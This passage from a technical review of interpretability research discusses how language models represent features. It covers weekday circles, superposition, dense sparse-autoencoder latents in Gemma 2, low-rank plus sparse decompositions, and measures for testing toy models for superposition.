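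Two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, also have circles for days and months. On 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral gave the right day 31 times, Llama 29 times and GPT-2 only 8 times, so a model can have the circle without being able to calculate with it. To test whether Mistral and Llama used the circle, Engels and colleagues moved the activation vector to another day's position on it and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

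Engels and colleagues also saw signs that the circle was continuous. Adding "very early" to a mention of Monday moved the point toward Sunday, and "very late" moved it toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found similar shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubted that they represented time. Clock times moved the point by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" had about as much effect as clock times. Pushing the vector halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by at most about a minute. A push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does have a usable signal for the time of day, but not on the circle.

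The space between the days did not represent uncertainty either. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the points toward the centre of the circle rather than around it. In excerpts from web text, points for the same day were widely scattered, mostly because the context shifted all seven days together. After subtracting this shift, Gupta and colleagues found seven separate clusters, and they interpret the circle as seven discrete states arranged in a ring. Because days of the week are themselves discrete, the researchers leave open whether representations of continuous concepts such as colour behave differently. They also note that circles can arise from patterns in the training data, and cite work suggesting that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition.

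### Multidimensional but rare

The circles are evidence against the idea that every feature is a single direction, but not against sparsity. Most tokens have nothing to do with days of the week, so the weekday circle is rarely active. Engels and colleagues kept the superposition hypothesis but let each feature occupy a small subspace instead of a single direction. In their version, an activation vector is a sum of many sparse features whose subspaces are nearly orthogonal.

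The number of dimensions a feature has is therefore separate from how often it is active. The Mess3 belief state is active on every token because the network's only input is Mess3 data. In a general language model, a belief about the state of a chess game would presumably be active only in texts about chess.

A defender of the sparse view can also describe the circle itself with sparse latents that "tile" it, each covering one stretch. Three latents with directions 120 degrees apart are enough to reconstruct every point exactly, with at most two active at once. But Engels and colleagues point out that the sparsity penalty discourages solutions that need several active latents, so an SAE is likely to learn many latents around the circle instead.

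Tiling requires a larger dictionary. If only one latent may be active at a time, seven evenly spaced latents lose about 6.5% of the squared length of points spread evenly around a circle. Reducing the loss to 1% takes 18 latents, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 58. The number of latents needed rises steeply with the number of dimensions. Reducing the error tenfold takes about three times as many latents on a curve, ten times as many on a surface, and over 300 times as many on a five-dimensional shape. If Gupta and colleagues are right that the weekdays form seven clusters, seven latents are enough to tile them.

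*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found tiling, in which individual latents respond to particular ranges of a concept's values, in both artificial data and real models. The SAEs tiled unevenly, splitting some parts of a shape more finely than necessary and covering others with several redundant latents. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that an SAE has captured the shape coherently.

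Tiling also creates a problem for the sparse view. If a hundred latents evenly tile a circle that is active on every input, each latent is active on 1% of inputs and has a narrow, clear meaning. The dictionary then seems to contain a hundred rare features, but the network represents one quantity that is always present. A researcher could not detect this from the latents' activation rates, but might from the arrangement of their directions.

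### The weak and strong hypotheses

Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, agrees with Barez and colleagues that there is now considerable evidence for the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis (some features are directions). But Smith argues more broadly that the success of SAEs provides little evidence for the strong form (all or nearly all features are directions), because a method that searches for directions could find the same ones in a network that also stores information in other ways.

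Smith separates both hypotheses from the assumption that people can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. For example, a network might have a direction that tracks how many times it has repeated some internal step. This direction would make sense only to someone who understood the computation it belonged to. If the strong hypothesis and this assumption both hold, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a network. Smith doubts both, so he also doubts that cataloguing more and more latents will lead to a full understanding.

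One of his reasons comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can follow a rule without explicitly representing it. The chess program AlphaZero, for example, may choose a move because it came out best in a long search through possible continuations, and no internal variable may represent that reason. This weakens the argument that a language model must have more features than neurons because it has learned facts about so many people. The model may have learned a fact without giving it a direction of its own.

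The strong hypothesis is difficult to test. A commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that existing techniques can't distinguish a network that violates the hypothesis from one whose directions people don't understand. Smith replied that the hypothesis seems to predict that wide enough SAEs will converge on a fixed set of features, but he knew of no evidence that they do, even in toy models.

There is limited evidence for nonlinear representations. Engels and colleagues cite work by Csordás and colleagues on recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an extra component to predict an SAE's errors on a language model from the SAE's latents, using both linear terms and products of pairs of latents. The component reduced the reconstruction error by 23%, but 95.5% of that improvement came from the linear terms. This suggests that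 pairwise products matter little in that model, but the experiment didn't test other kinds of nonlinearity.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Rotating the feature directions is not the only way to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. Suppose a layer of ReLU neurons has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Some neurons together approximate the first square with straight-line pieces, and the others approximate the second. Every neuron responds to both x and y, but the layer represents only two quantities and may have many more than two neurons. A network could also store information in a vector's length, so that the same direction means one thing when the vector is short and another when it is long. A neuron along that direction would look polysemantic even if the layer used no other directions.

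A more extreme possibility is that a network memorises unrelated items by giving each one its own pattern of activations. Twenty neurons that each take the value +1 or −1 can label 1,048,576 items uniquely. Each neuron is then +1 for half of the items, which need have nothing in common. Known constructions of this kind often require implausibly precise weights, so ordinary training might not find them.

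Yet this code also satisfies the definition of superposition that Prieto and colleagues gave. Treat each item as a feature that is 1 when the item is present and 0 otherwise, and use its label as its direction. If exactly one item is present at a time, the activation vector h fits the additive model exactly. The inner product of h with the label wᵢ is 20 if item i is present and at most 18 if it is not, so

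f̂ᵢ = ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ − 19)

recovers every feature perfectly. The layer can be said to have twenty dense variables or over a million extremely sparse features, and both descriptions fit the activation vectors.

The difference appears when two items are present at once and the network adds their labels. If the labels differ in ten places, the sum has ten zeros, and 512 different pairs of items would produce the same vector, so no decoder can tell which pair was present. Superposition, as Elhage and colleagues describe it, allows several features to be active together if the number active is small enough for the width. To distinguish the two kinds of code, an experimenter therefore needs inputs that activate several candidate features at once.

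## The case for a mixture of sparse and dense parts

Ordinary text has both dense and sparse properties. Every token has a position in its sentence, but very few tokens refer to Martin Luther King. A network that represented both kinds of property would have a few variables in use on every input and a very large number of features that are usually zero. Under the mixed view, both should appear in the same activation vector.

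As an equation, it adds two terms to the additive model:

h = Uc + Wf + e

U is a matrix with r columns, where r is much smaller than the width m, and c is a list of r values that are mostly non-zero on a typical input. The product Uc is "low-rank", meaning it always lies in the same r-dimensional subspace. Wf is the sparse combination of many directions, and e is the error, which is what neither part captures. The mixed model reduces to the sparse view when r is zero and to the dense view when Wf is left out. It therefore always fits at least as well as either, so a good fit is weak evidence for it.

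The error is substantial in practice. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with 64 active latents per token on the middle layers of several language models. These SAEs left 12% to 33% of the variance outside the single most variable direction unexplained. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that a linear function of the activation vector predicts much of the SAE error, so the error is not pure noise.

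### Telling the two parts apart

Splitting a sum into its parts requires some assumption about what the parts look like. Robust PCA is the classical case in which such a split works. In a common application, each column of a matrix M is one frame of a video from a fixed camera. The background hardly changes, so it forms a low-rank matrix L. People walking past alter a few pixels in each frame, and these changes form a sparse matrix S. Robust PCA looks for the pair with L + S = M that minimises

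‖L‖* + λ‖S‖₁

The first term is the sum of L's singular values, which stands in for its rank. The second is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, which stands in for the number of non-zero ones. For a matrix with n rows and n columns and λ = 1/√n, this procedure recovers both parts exactly, with high probability, under three conditions:

- L is not itself sparse, because its singular vectors are spread over many rows and columns.
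- S is not itself low-rank. Non-zero entries at random positions are enough for this.
- The rank of L is at most a constant times n/(log n)², and at most a fixed fraction of S's entries are non-zero.

A matrix with a single non-zero entry breaks the first two conditions. It has rank one and it is sparse, so it could belong to either part.

Robust PCA would apply directly to a matrix of activation vectors if each sparse feature used only a few neurons. But in the mixed model the sparse features have unknown directions that can involve every neuron, and this makes the split ambiguous. For any matrix A with r rows and one column per feature,

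Uc + Wf = U(c + Af) + (W − UA)f

Both sides have a low-rank part in the same subspace and use the same sparse values f. They differ only in the directions of the sparse features and the values of the dense variables. For example, a layer of width two might have a dense variable along (1, 0) and a rare feature with direction (1, 1). A rare feature with direction (0, 1) that also raises the dense variable by one whenever it is active would produce the same activation vectors. Choosing between the two descriptions requires a further assumption, such as that the dense variables are uncorrelated with the sparse features. The subspace is better determined, because two inputs with the same sparse values differ only within it, apart from the error.

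An SAE has no separate low-rank part, but its latents can serve as one. Latents cannot be negative, so the SAE can represent a dense variable along a direction u with two latents, one for u and one for −u, only one of which is active at a time. A few dense variables would then add only a few active latents per token. These latents would be active on a large share of tokens, and SAEs trained on language models do contain such latents.

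### Dense latents in Gemma 2

Sun and colleagues studied dense latents, which in earlier work were typically active on 10% to 50% of tokens. They mainly used Gemma Scope, Google's published collection of SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but also trained their own SAEs.

The dense latents tended to come in antipodal pairs. Each latent was compared with every other one by multiplying two cosine similarities, one between their encoder weights and one between their decoder directions. This product is close to 1 when the two latents have nearly opposite encoder weights and nearly opposite decoder directions. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a product above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

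Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, showed that the SAE objective itself favours such pairs. Suppose the data consist of a single number x, and the sparsity penalty has a very small weight. The SAE then reconstructs x almost exactly, as an offset b plus or minus the value of a latent, so the penalty is the average distance between x and b, which is smallest when b is the median of x. If x has its lowest value on more than half of inputs, that value is the median, and one latent can represent every value above it. Otherwise the data lie on both sides of b, so the SAE needs two latents with opposite directions, and adding a third never lowers the loss.

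Each latent of a pair is therefore active on at most half of inputs, which fits the observed ceiling of 50%. The pairing comes from the method, but whether a variable gets a pair depends on the data. A feature active on 30% of tokens counts as dense and needs only one latent, so a pair suggests a variable in use even more often. Dorrell also reports that the pairs disappear in SAEs whose latents can take negative values. The proof covers one variable in isolation and an SAE at its optimum.

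### The retraining test

Sun and colleagues then tested whether dense latents reflect something in the activation vectors or are a by-product of SAE training. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed it from every activation vector. Then they trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained a third SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents.

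The SAE trained without the dense subspace learned almost no dense latents, while the control still learned many. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents gave the same result. Longer training did not remove dense latents, since their number stabilized early.

### What dense latents do

If dense latents reflect variables that the model constantly uses, it should be possible to identify some of those variables. Sun and colleagues looked for several kinds.

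Some dense latents track position. The researchers compared the activation vector's component along each dense latent's direction with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break and the start of the text. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, and latents that track position in the whole text occurred throughout the model. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks that the researchers inserted, so they seem to track real paragraphs. In the early layers, many other dense latents separated nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from function words and punctuation.

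In the middle layers, some latents stayed active over long stretches of text but meant something different in each text. One pair seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one article, and healthcare from a press conference in another. To test this, Sun and colleagues pushed the activation vector toward one latent of a pair while the model continued a text. A second language model then judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the most responsive pairs, the second model could not decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that such directions act like registers that hold the current topic, though they could not rule out that the directions have a fixed, abstract meaning that is hard to name.

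Near the output, the dense latents had other roles. Layer 25 had 114 latents that raised or lowered the scores of next tokens starting with a particular letter. Of these, 21 were dense. They made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents, so the layer had about 105 dense latents. The dense latents therefore span at most about 105 of the layer's 2,304 dimensions, or under 5%.

For 40% of the dense latents in that layer, more than a fifth of the length of the encoder weights lay in the ten directions with the least direct effect on the next-token scores. Some of these latents regulated how certain the model's predictions were. Gemma 2 rescales the activation vector according to its size before computing the scores. A component with no direct effect on the scores still makes the vector larger, so the rescaling shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. Removing one pair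 of these latents made the predictions more certain, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers held the rescaling fixed.

One antipodal pair of latents reconstructed most of the first principal component, but the other dense latents lay mostly outside the span of the top five. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even where the latents span the right subspace, individual latents may be mixtures of the model's own variables, because SAE training does little to separate variables that are so often active together.

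### A linear path beside the SAE

Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, built the mixed model into the SAE. Alongside the usual sparse dictionary, they added a linear path that compresses the activation vector to r numbers and expands them again. If A is the matrix that compresses and B the one that expands, the reconstruction has the form

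ĥ = BAh + W_dec z + b_dec

On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a path with r = 24, about 1% of the width, reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. With the same number of active latents, the remaining dictionary also did better on tests of how well a few latents pick out a known concept. But the count of active latents excludes the path, so the combined model has 24 extra numbers to describe each vector. Delisle and Tan tested a path for a single direction and used one fewer active latent to compensate. On three models, including Gemma-2-2B, 68% to 80% of the improvement in reconstruction remained.

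The path had captured something close to the top 24 principal components, including a few neurons with unusually large values. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding only if most dense latents lie beyond the first five components, or if the SAEs in the two projects learn different things.

Deng and colleagues then removed the low-rank part from the model. Its cross-entropy, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose 7.5-fold. Removing the top 24 principal components raised it only 2.8-fold, and ablating the 787 latents most closely aligned with the low-rank part raised it 2.9-fold. They also classified questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, by subject. Ablating 2,048 latents related to the subjects left the accuracy almost unchanged, but removing the low-rank part reduced it from 98.7% to chance. They call the low-rank part a "computational scaffold" and conclude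 that sparse dictionaries represent it inefficiently.

### What removing a part can show

The removals show that the model depends on the low-rank part, but not that this part carries the lost information. Gemma 2 chooses among about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a cross-entropy of ln 256,000, or about 12.5. A 7.5-fold rise exceeds this for any starting value above 1.7, and models of this size usually score higher than that on ordinary text. The damaged model therefore probably did worse than uniform guessing, which requires no information. Losing information could not cause this by itself, but pushing later layers outside the range of inputs they were trained on could.

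*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) shows how this can happen. Cancedda removed the 5% of directions in Llama 2 13B with the least direct effect on the next-token scores, and the predictions became much worse. When he instead swapped the contents of these directions between texts, most of the damage disappeared. The swap left only the first token unchanged, because it is the same special marker in every text. Removing the directions from the first token alone brought the damage back.

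The explanation is a mechanism called an attention sink. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over earlier tokens, even when none of them is relevant, and the model learns to send the excess to the first token. An early layer marks that token with a very large vector. Deleting the mark breaks the mechanism, even though the mark is the same in every text and so contains no information about any particular one. When Cancedda kept the mark and removed a quarter of all directions after layer 12, the loss rose only from 2.47 to 2.74.

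The low-rank part in Gemma-2-2B includes neurons with unusually large values, so it may play a similar role. This could also explain why two nearly identical subspaces had such different effects. If a vector has a component of length 100 along one direction, removing a direction five degrees away still leaves a component of 8.7, which may be enough to keep the mechanism working. Swapping the low-rank part between texts would be more informative than deleting it. If the predictions then moved toward the other text, that would show that the part carries information about the text. Sun and colleagues came closer to this test when they steered context latents, which did change the topic.

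Delisle and Tan traced another problem with ablating latents to the same large values. Suppose the activation vector has a component of length one along a dominant direction v. A single latent with direction v can reconstruct this component, but so can two latents with directions (v + q)/√2 and (v − q)/√2, where q is any direction at right angles to v, because the q parts cancel. Training a TopK SAE doesn't penalize the size of latent activations, so it doesn't favor either solution as long as enough latents are active. Removing one of the two latents loses half of v and leaves a component of length one half along q. In four models, Delisle and Tan found that removing only the parts at right angles to the dominant direction reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage from ablation. The choice of q also changes between training runs. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest ablation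 effects had no match in another run.

Gemma-2-2B is one of the less affected models, since 87% of its top 50 latents recur. Delisle and Tan also found two latents closely aligned with its first principal component in every run. But the result shows why ablating latents doesn't cleanly measure what the network itself uses.

### Large values on a few tokens or patches

A direction can account for most of the variance and still be inactive on most inputs. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the first principal component accounts for 97% of the variance. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each text, its share fell to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the first component still accounted for 99.7%. The Llama component is low-rank, but it is active on only one token per text, so by the one-in-ten standard it is closer to a sparse feature than to a dense one. A method that identifies the low-rank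 part by variance can therefore include rare signals along with those in constant use.

Vision models show a similar pattern. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes an activation vector for each. In DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, the first principal component accounts for 96.2% of the variance across patches. An SAE left only 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but it failed to explain 34.3% of the variance outside that component. Handling the component separately reduced the 34.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller improvement than we might expect from a large dense part spread over all patches.

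Earlier researchers had found that vision transformers store intermediate results in some background patches, whose activation vectors become very large. They gave the models extra tokens, called registers, to use instead. With registers, the first component's share of the variance across DINOv2's patches fell to about 4%. The dominant component in this model is therefore mostly temporary storage that can move elsewhere, and it gives little support to the idea that images themselves require a few variables that are always active. It does show that a network can add a large low-rank signal to a finer-grained code.

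### Dense latents as artefacts

Dense latents could instead result from how researchers train SAEs. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) described this as an open question, and other researchers had already added penalties to the SAE loss to remove such latents.

Too weak a sparsity constraint can produce dense latents. An SAE that may use k latents at once can learn something like the top k principal components and use them on every input. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes solutions of this kind for GPT-2 small, which has a width of 768. Many dense latents began to appear at around k = 256 and were especially common at k = 512, where the latents also seemed harder to interpret. This explanation is less convincing for SAEs with far fewer active latents. Sun and colleagues varied the number of active latents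 and the dictionary size in SAEs for Gemma 2, and the dense latents aligned with the first principal component persisted without becoming much more numerous. They reported this check only for that kind of dense latent.

The retraining test rules out the simplest version of the objection. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAE would have formed them along other directions. It did not, so something about the removed subspace leads SAEs to form dense latents.

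That property need not be a dense variable. A thousand rare features that share ten dimensions also keep those dimensions in use on most inputs, and an SAE might cover them with twenty dense latents instead of learning the thousand features. Removing the ten dimensions would then remove the thousand features too, leaving a new SAE nothing there to form dense latents from, so the retraining test would give the same result. The control also matched the number of latents removed but not the variance they carried, so the result could partly reflect how much variance the researchers removed. They ran the test on one layer, near the output, where dense latents are more common than in the middle of the model.

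The functions of the latents are better evidence on this point. Every token has a position, which researchers can measure without an SAE, so a latent that tracks position is unlikely to be a mixture of unrelated sparse features. The letter latents are more ambiguous. One for next tokens that begin with "R" was active on 16% of tokens, while one for "BR" was active on 0.6%. These look like broader and narrower versions of the same kind of feature, but a 10% threshold classifies the first as dense and the second as sparse. There is therefore good evidence that Gemma 2 uses some variables frequently, but it does not show that all dense latents represent such variables, or that the rest of the activation vector is a sparse combination of features.

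### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about how activation vectors decompose. The table applies when sparse features are roughly equal in strength and not strongly correlated. Otherwise, they too can concentrate the variance in a few directions.

| Test | Sparse view | Dense view | Mixed view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features a decoder can recover | More than the width, if few are active at once | No more than the width | More than the width, mostly outside the dense subspace |
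| Inputs that activate many features together | Errors grow with the number active | Little interference between variables | Errors grow for rare features but not for dense variables |
| Variance by direction (SVD, PCA) | Spread over most dimensions | Concentrated in a few, with little left over | A few large directions, then a long tail |
| Least Gaussian directions (ICA) | Many, with values usually near zero | Few, with values that vary on every input | Many of the first kind and a few of the second |
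| Activation rates of SAE latents | Low for nearly all | High for many, or low for latents that tile one shape | Low for most, high for a small group |
| Wider SAE dictionaries | New latents until the features run out | Finer and finer tiles of the same shapes | More rare latents, about the same number of dense ones |
| Linear path beside the SAE | Little gain beyond that from the extra numbers | The path captures nearly everything | Dense latents mostly disappear and rare ones remain |

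## How to test a toy model for superposition

In a toy model, the experimenter can read the feature directions off the weight matrix W and check whether a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. But some obvious measures can't distinguish a network that packs 160 features into 20 dimensions from one that stores 20 blurred mixtures of those features.

### The procedure

The standard test uses the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, with its tied decoder and ReLU, and has five steps:

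1. Choose the number of features d, the width m, the activity rate p and the importance of each feature.
2. Train the network from several random starts, until neither the loss nor WᵀW changes any more.
3. Inspect WᵀW and the offsets b.
4. Compute the measures described below, using new inputs.
5. Repeat everything with three controls: a network without the ReLU, inputs with p = 1, and a width of m = d.

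Unequal importances make the result easier to read. With the features listed in order of importance, a network without superposition should keep the first m and drop the rest, so any extra feature stands out. Equal importances are better for studying how the network arranges features, because the loss weights them all the same.

The activity rate p should range from 1 down to 0.01 or lower, because sharing dimensions only helps when features are active rarely enough. Shi and colleagues describe a rough guide from Scherlis and colleagues, who analysed a related model with a quadratic loss. The guide uses a feature's kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of its deviation from the mean, divided by its squared variance. Features of intermediate importance can share dimensions in the best solution when their kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve. For features that are uniform between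 0 and 1 when active, kurtosis reaches 3 at p ≈ 0.41. The ReLU network has its own thresholds, such as 0.57 for two equally important features on one line, so the guide only suggests which activity rates to test.

How often features are active together depends on the number of features as well as on p, the rate at which each one is active. With 160 features and p = 0.01, about 20% of inputs have no active feature, 32% have one and 48% have two or more.

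Several random starts are necessary because gradient descent has trouble moving from one arrangement of features to another. For five features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues got clean results only by training each network several times and keeping the one with the lowest loss. They found two dimensions much harder to optimise than three. Keeping the best run makes sense for finding the arrangement with the lowest loss, but reporting all the runs shows what training usually produces.

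### Reading WᵀW

The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is the overlap ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩, which shows how much feature j contributes to the model's reading of feature i. WᵀW is easier to interpret than W because rotating the hidden space changes the entries of W but not those of WᵀW. With unequal importances and no superposition, WᵀW has ones on the diagonal for the first m features and zeros everywhere else. The offset is then zero for each stored feature and equals the average value, p/2, for each dropped one. With superposition, more than m diagonal entries are near one, and some entries off the diagonal are non-zero.

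The off-diagonal entries of WᵀW are not enough on their own to establish superposition, as the example of 160 features will show. The formal criterion, that WᵀW has no inverse, is not enough either. The rank of WᵀW is at most m, so it never has an inverse when d is greater than m, even if the network has dropped every feature after the m-th. The criterion is only informative after removing the columns of W that are close to zero.

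The choice of inputs can also hide superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network of width ten on two sets of ten features, where the features in each set were always active together. The feature directions within each set were nearly at right angles, and the overlaps were between the sets. A researcher who used inputs only from the first set would find ten features in ten dimensions and conclude there was no superposition.

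### The controls

The linear network shows what compression looks like without superposition. If the features are independent, overlap between feature directions never lowers its loss, so its loss should match that of the best code with orthogonal directions. If a measure indicates superposition in this network, the measure is wrong. A ReLU network trained on dense inputs, where every feature is always active, should behave like the linear one, so it can be used for the same check.

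The m = d control tests whether training works. Every feature can have its own dimension, so WᵀW should become the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere) at every activity rate.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports this control with 20 features in 20 dimensions. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of the features appeared to share dimensions at p = 0.05, and about 82% at p = 0.01. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero. Bal attributes the early result to the network learning slowly about rare features, because each appears in few training batches.

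The ReLU probably adds to the problem. When only one feature is active, negative overlaps cause no error, so only inputs with several active features push negatively overlapping directions to right angles. At p = 0.01, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000, or about 150 times in 1,500 steps with batches of 1,024 inputs. Separating the pair also reduces the loss very little. If the network stored the 20 features as ten antipodal pairs and left half of its dimensions empty, the error would be only 0.5% of the total variance. A loss that has flattened out near zero is therefore weak evidence that training has finished, and it is worth checking that WᵀW has stopped changing too.

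At m = d, random initialization can also leave features sharing neurons, and longer training may not separate them. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues in which several features started closest to the same neuron by chance, and noise or a sparsity penalty kept them there. If the main runs use noise or penalties, the control should too.

### Column norms

The squared norm ‖wᵢ‖², the i-th diagonal entry of WᵀW, shows whether the network stores feature i, but not whether the feature shares its dimension with other features.

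The squared norms also depend on the decoder. If the decoder has its own weights, doubling W and halving the decoder leaves the output unchanged but multiplies every squared norm by four. Even with a tied decoder, negative offsets raise the norms, as in the pentagon.

Adding up the squared norms of the features' weight vectors gives a rough count of the stored features. Elhage and colleagues divided the number of hidden dimensions, m, by this sum to get the dimensions per feature. However, the sum is the same for 20 fully stored features as for 40 with squared norms of one half. Negative offsets also inflate it.

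### Feature dimensionality

Feature dimensionality is a score for how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

The sum includes j = i. If wᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, that is the only nonzero term and Dᵢ is 1. For a feature in an antipodal pair, the sum has two equal terms and Dᵢ is 1/2. Multiplying all the directions by the same number does not change Dᵢ.

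The scores obey a bound:

D₁ + D₂ + … + D_d ≤ m

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a short proof. Let K = WWᵀ, which is an m-by-m matrix, and suppose that W uses all m dimensions, so that K has an inverse. The denominator of Dᵢ equals wᵢᵀKwᵢ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀKwᵢ)(wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ)

Dividing by the denominator shows that Dᵢ is at most wᵢᵀK⁻¹wᵢ. Summed over all features, these upper limits equal the trace of K⁻¹K, which is m. The scores reach the bound when K only stretches each direction, so that Kwᵢ = λwᵢ for some number λ. In that case

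Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖²/λ

Scores that add up to approximately m show that a network uses all its dimensions, but not that it stores more than m features. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 toy networks with 1,024 features, widths from 16 to 512, and activity rates from 1 down to 0.01. The scores added up to approximately m throughout, for dense inputs as well as sparse ones.

Dᵢ also ignores the sign of the overlaps because it squares them. Two on/off features each score 1/2 whether they point in opposite directions or the same direction. A ReLU can read either of two opposite features when it is active alone, but no decoder can tell which of two features in the same direction is active.

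### Recovery and the gain over an orthogonal code

To measure how well the features can be recovered, the experimenter needs R² for each feature, since neither the norms nor the dimensionality measures this. R² should be calculated for more than one kind of decoder: the network's own, the best linear map from h to the features, and something more flexible, such as a sparse optimisation procedure. Shi and colleagues define a "packing degree" as the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder can recover to a chosen tolerance, divided by m. A value above one means that the decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

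If the features are independent and have equal variance σ², every linear decoder has a total squared error of at least (d − m)σ². The best linear decoder reaches this limit for any W that uses all m dimensions, so its mean R² is always m/d and can't be used to tell how the network arranges its directions. A higher mean R² requires a nonlinear decoder.

R² is also an average over inputs, so when features are rare it mostly reflects how well the decoder handles inputs with few active features. Calculating the error separately for inputs with one, two and three active features shows where the decoder starts to fail.

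The remaining measure shows whether overlapping directions improve reconstruction. Shi and colleagues define the gain as the lowest error of any code with orthogonal directions minus the lowest error for W, where both codes have the same width and the same class of decoder. If the features are independent and equally important, the best orthogonal code keeps the m features with the largest variance and predicts the average for the rest. Its error is the total variance of the dropped features, which can be calculated without training. If the features differ in importance, each variance is weighted by its feature's importance. The trained network's loss can stand in for the lowest error for W. This may understate the gain, since a better decoder might exist, but it cannot overstate it.

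Correlated features can let a layer outperform an orthogonal code without superposition. Suppose a layer of width one represents two rare features that are always active together but have independent values. An orthogonal code stores one feature and predicts the other from it, which leaves about 44% of the second feature's variance unexplained with the best linear decoder. Storing the sum of the two reduces the total error to about 25% of one feature's variance, but the layer then stores a single blended quantity, as PCA would. A linear network makes the same gain, so comparing against the linear control reveals this case.

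### 160 features in 20 dimensions

A network with d = 160 and m = 20 shows why no single measure is enough. If all features are always active, independent and equally important, the estimates stay close to the average of 0.5, typically deviating from it by about 0.1. The ReLU therefore changes almost nothing, and the network learns a linear solution.

In that solution, WᵀW is a projection: it keeps 20 dimensions of the 160-dimensional space of feature values and discards the rest. Since the features all have the same variance, any 20 dimensions are equally good, and there is no reason for the network to pick 20 individual features. Applying a projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, which means that Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² equals ‖wᵢ‖². So

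Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴/‖wᵢ‖² = ‖wᵢ‖²

The diagonal entries of this projection add up to 20, so the mean dimensionality and the mean squared norm are both 20/160 = 0.125. If training ends with a projection onto a random 20-dimensional subspace, most values lie between about 0.05 and 0.20. Each feature's R² equals its squared norm, so the network recovers no feature well.

Now suppose the features are rare and the network stores all 160 with directions of length one, spread evenly through the 20 dimensions. K stretches every direction by λ = 160/20 = 8, so Dᵢ = 1/8 = 0.125 again. The two networks can have the same 160 directions, except that the second network's are about 2.8 times as long. Their tables of overlaps would then differ only in scale, and a plot that adjusts its colours automatically would look the same for both.

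The table compares these two cases with a network that Bal trained on equally important features at p = 0.01. Bal reports a mean squared norm of 1.40 and a loss of 0.136, averaged over three random starts. Each feature has a variance of 0.0033, so the total variance is 0.529, and the best orthogonal code has an error of 140 × 0.0033, or about 0.463.

| Measure | Linear solution, dense features | Even packing, length one | Bal's network, p = 0.01 |
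|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared norm | 0.125 | 1 | 1.40 |
| Sum of squared norms | 20 | 160 | 224 |
| Mean D | 0.125 | 0.125 | about 0.11 |
| Mean R², best linear decoder | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Mean R², network's own decoder | 0.125 | depends on p and the offsets | 0.74 |
| Gain, as a share of total variance | 0 | depends on p | at least 62% |

The squared norms and the gain easily distinguish the first network from the others, while the dimensionality and the linear R² do not. Bal's network explains as much variance as an orthogonal code that stores 119 features perfectly, or about six per dimension. The sum of its squared norms, 224, exceeds the number of features, so it cannot be a literal count of features. We would expect norms this large from a network that uses negative offsets to remove interference.

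Whether Bal's network is in superposition under Prieto and colleagues' two-part definition depends on the tolerance. A mean R² of 0.74 would pass a tolerance of 0.3 if all features scored about the same, but it would fail a tolerance of 0.1. A different decoder might recover the features more accurately than the network's own.

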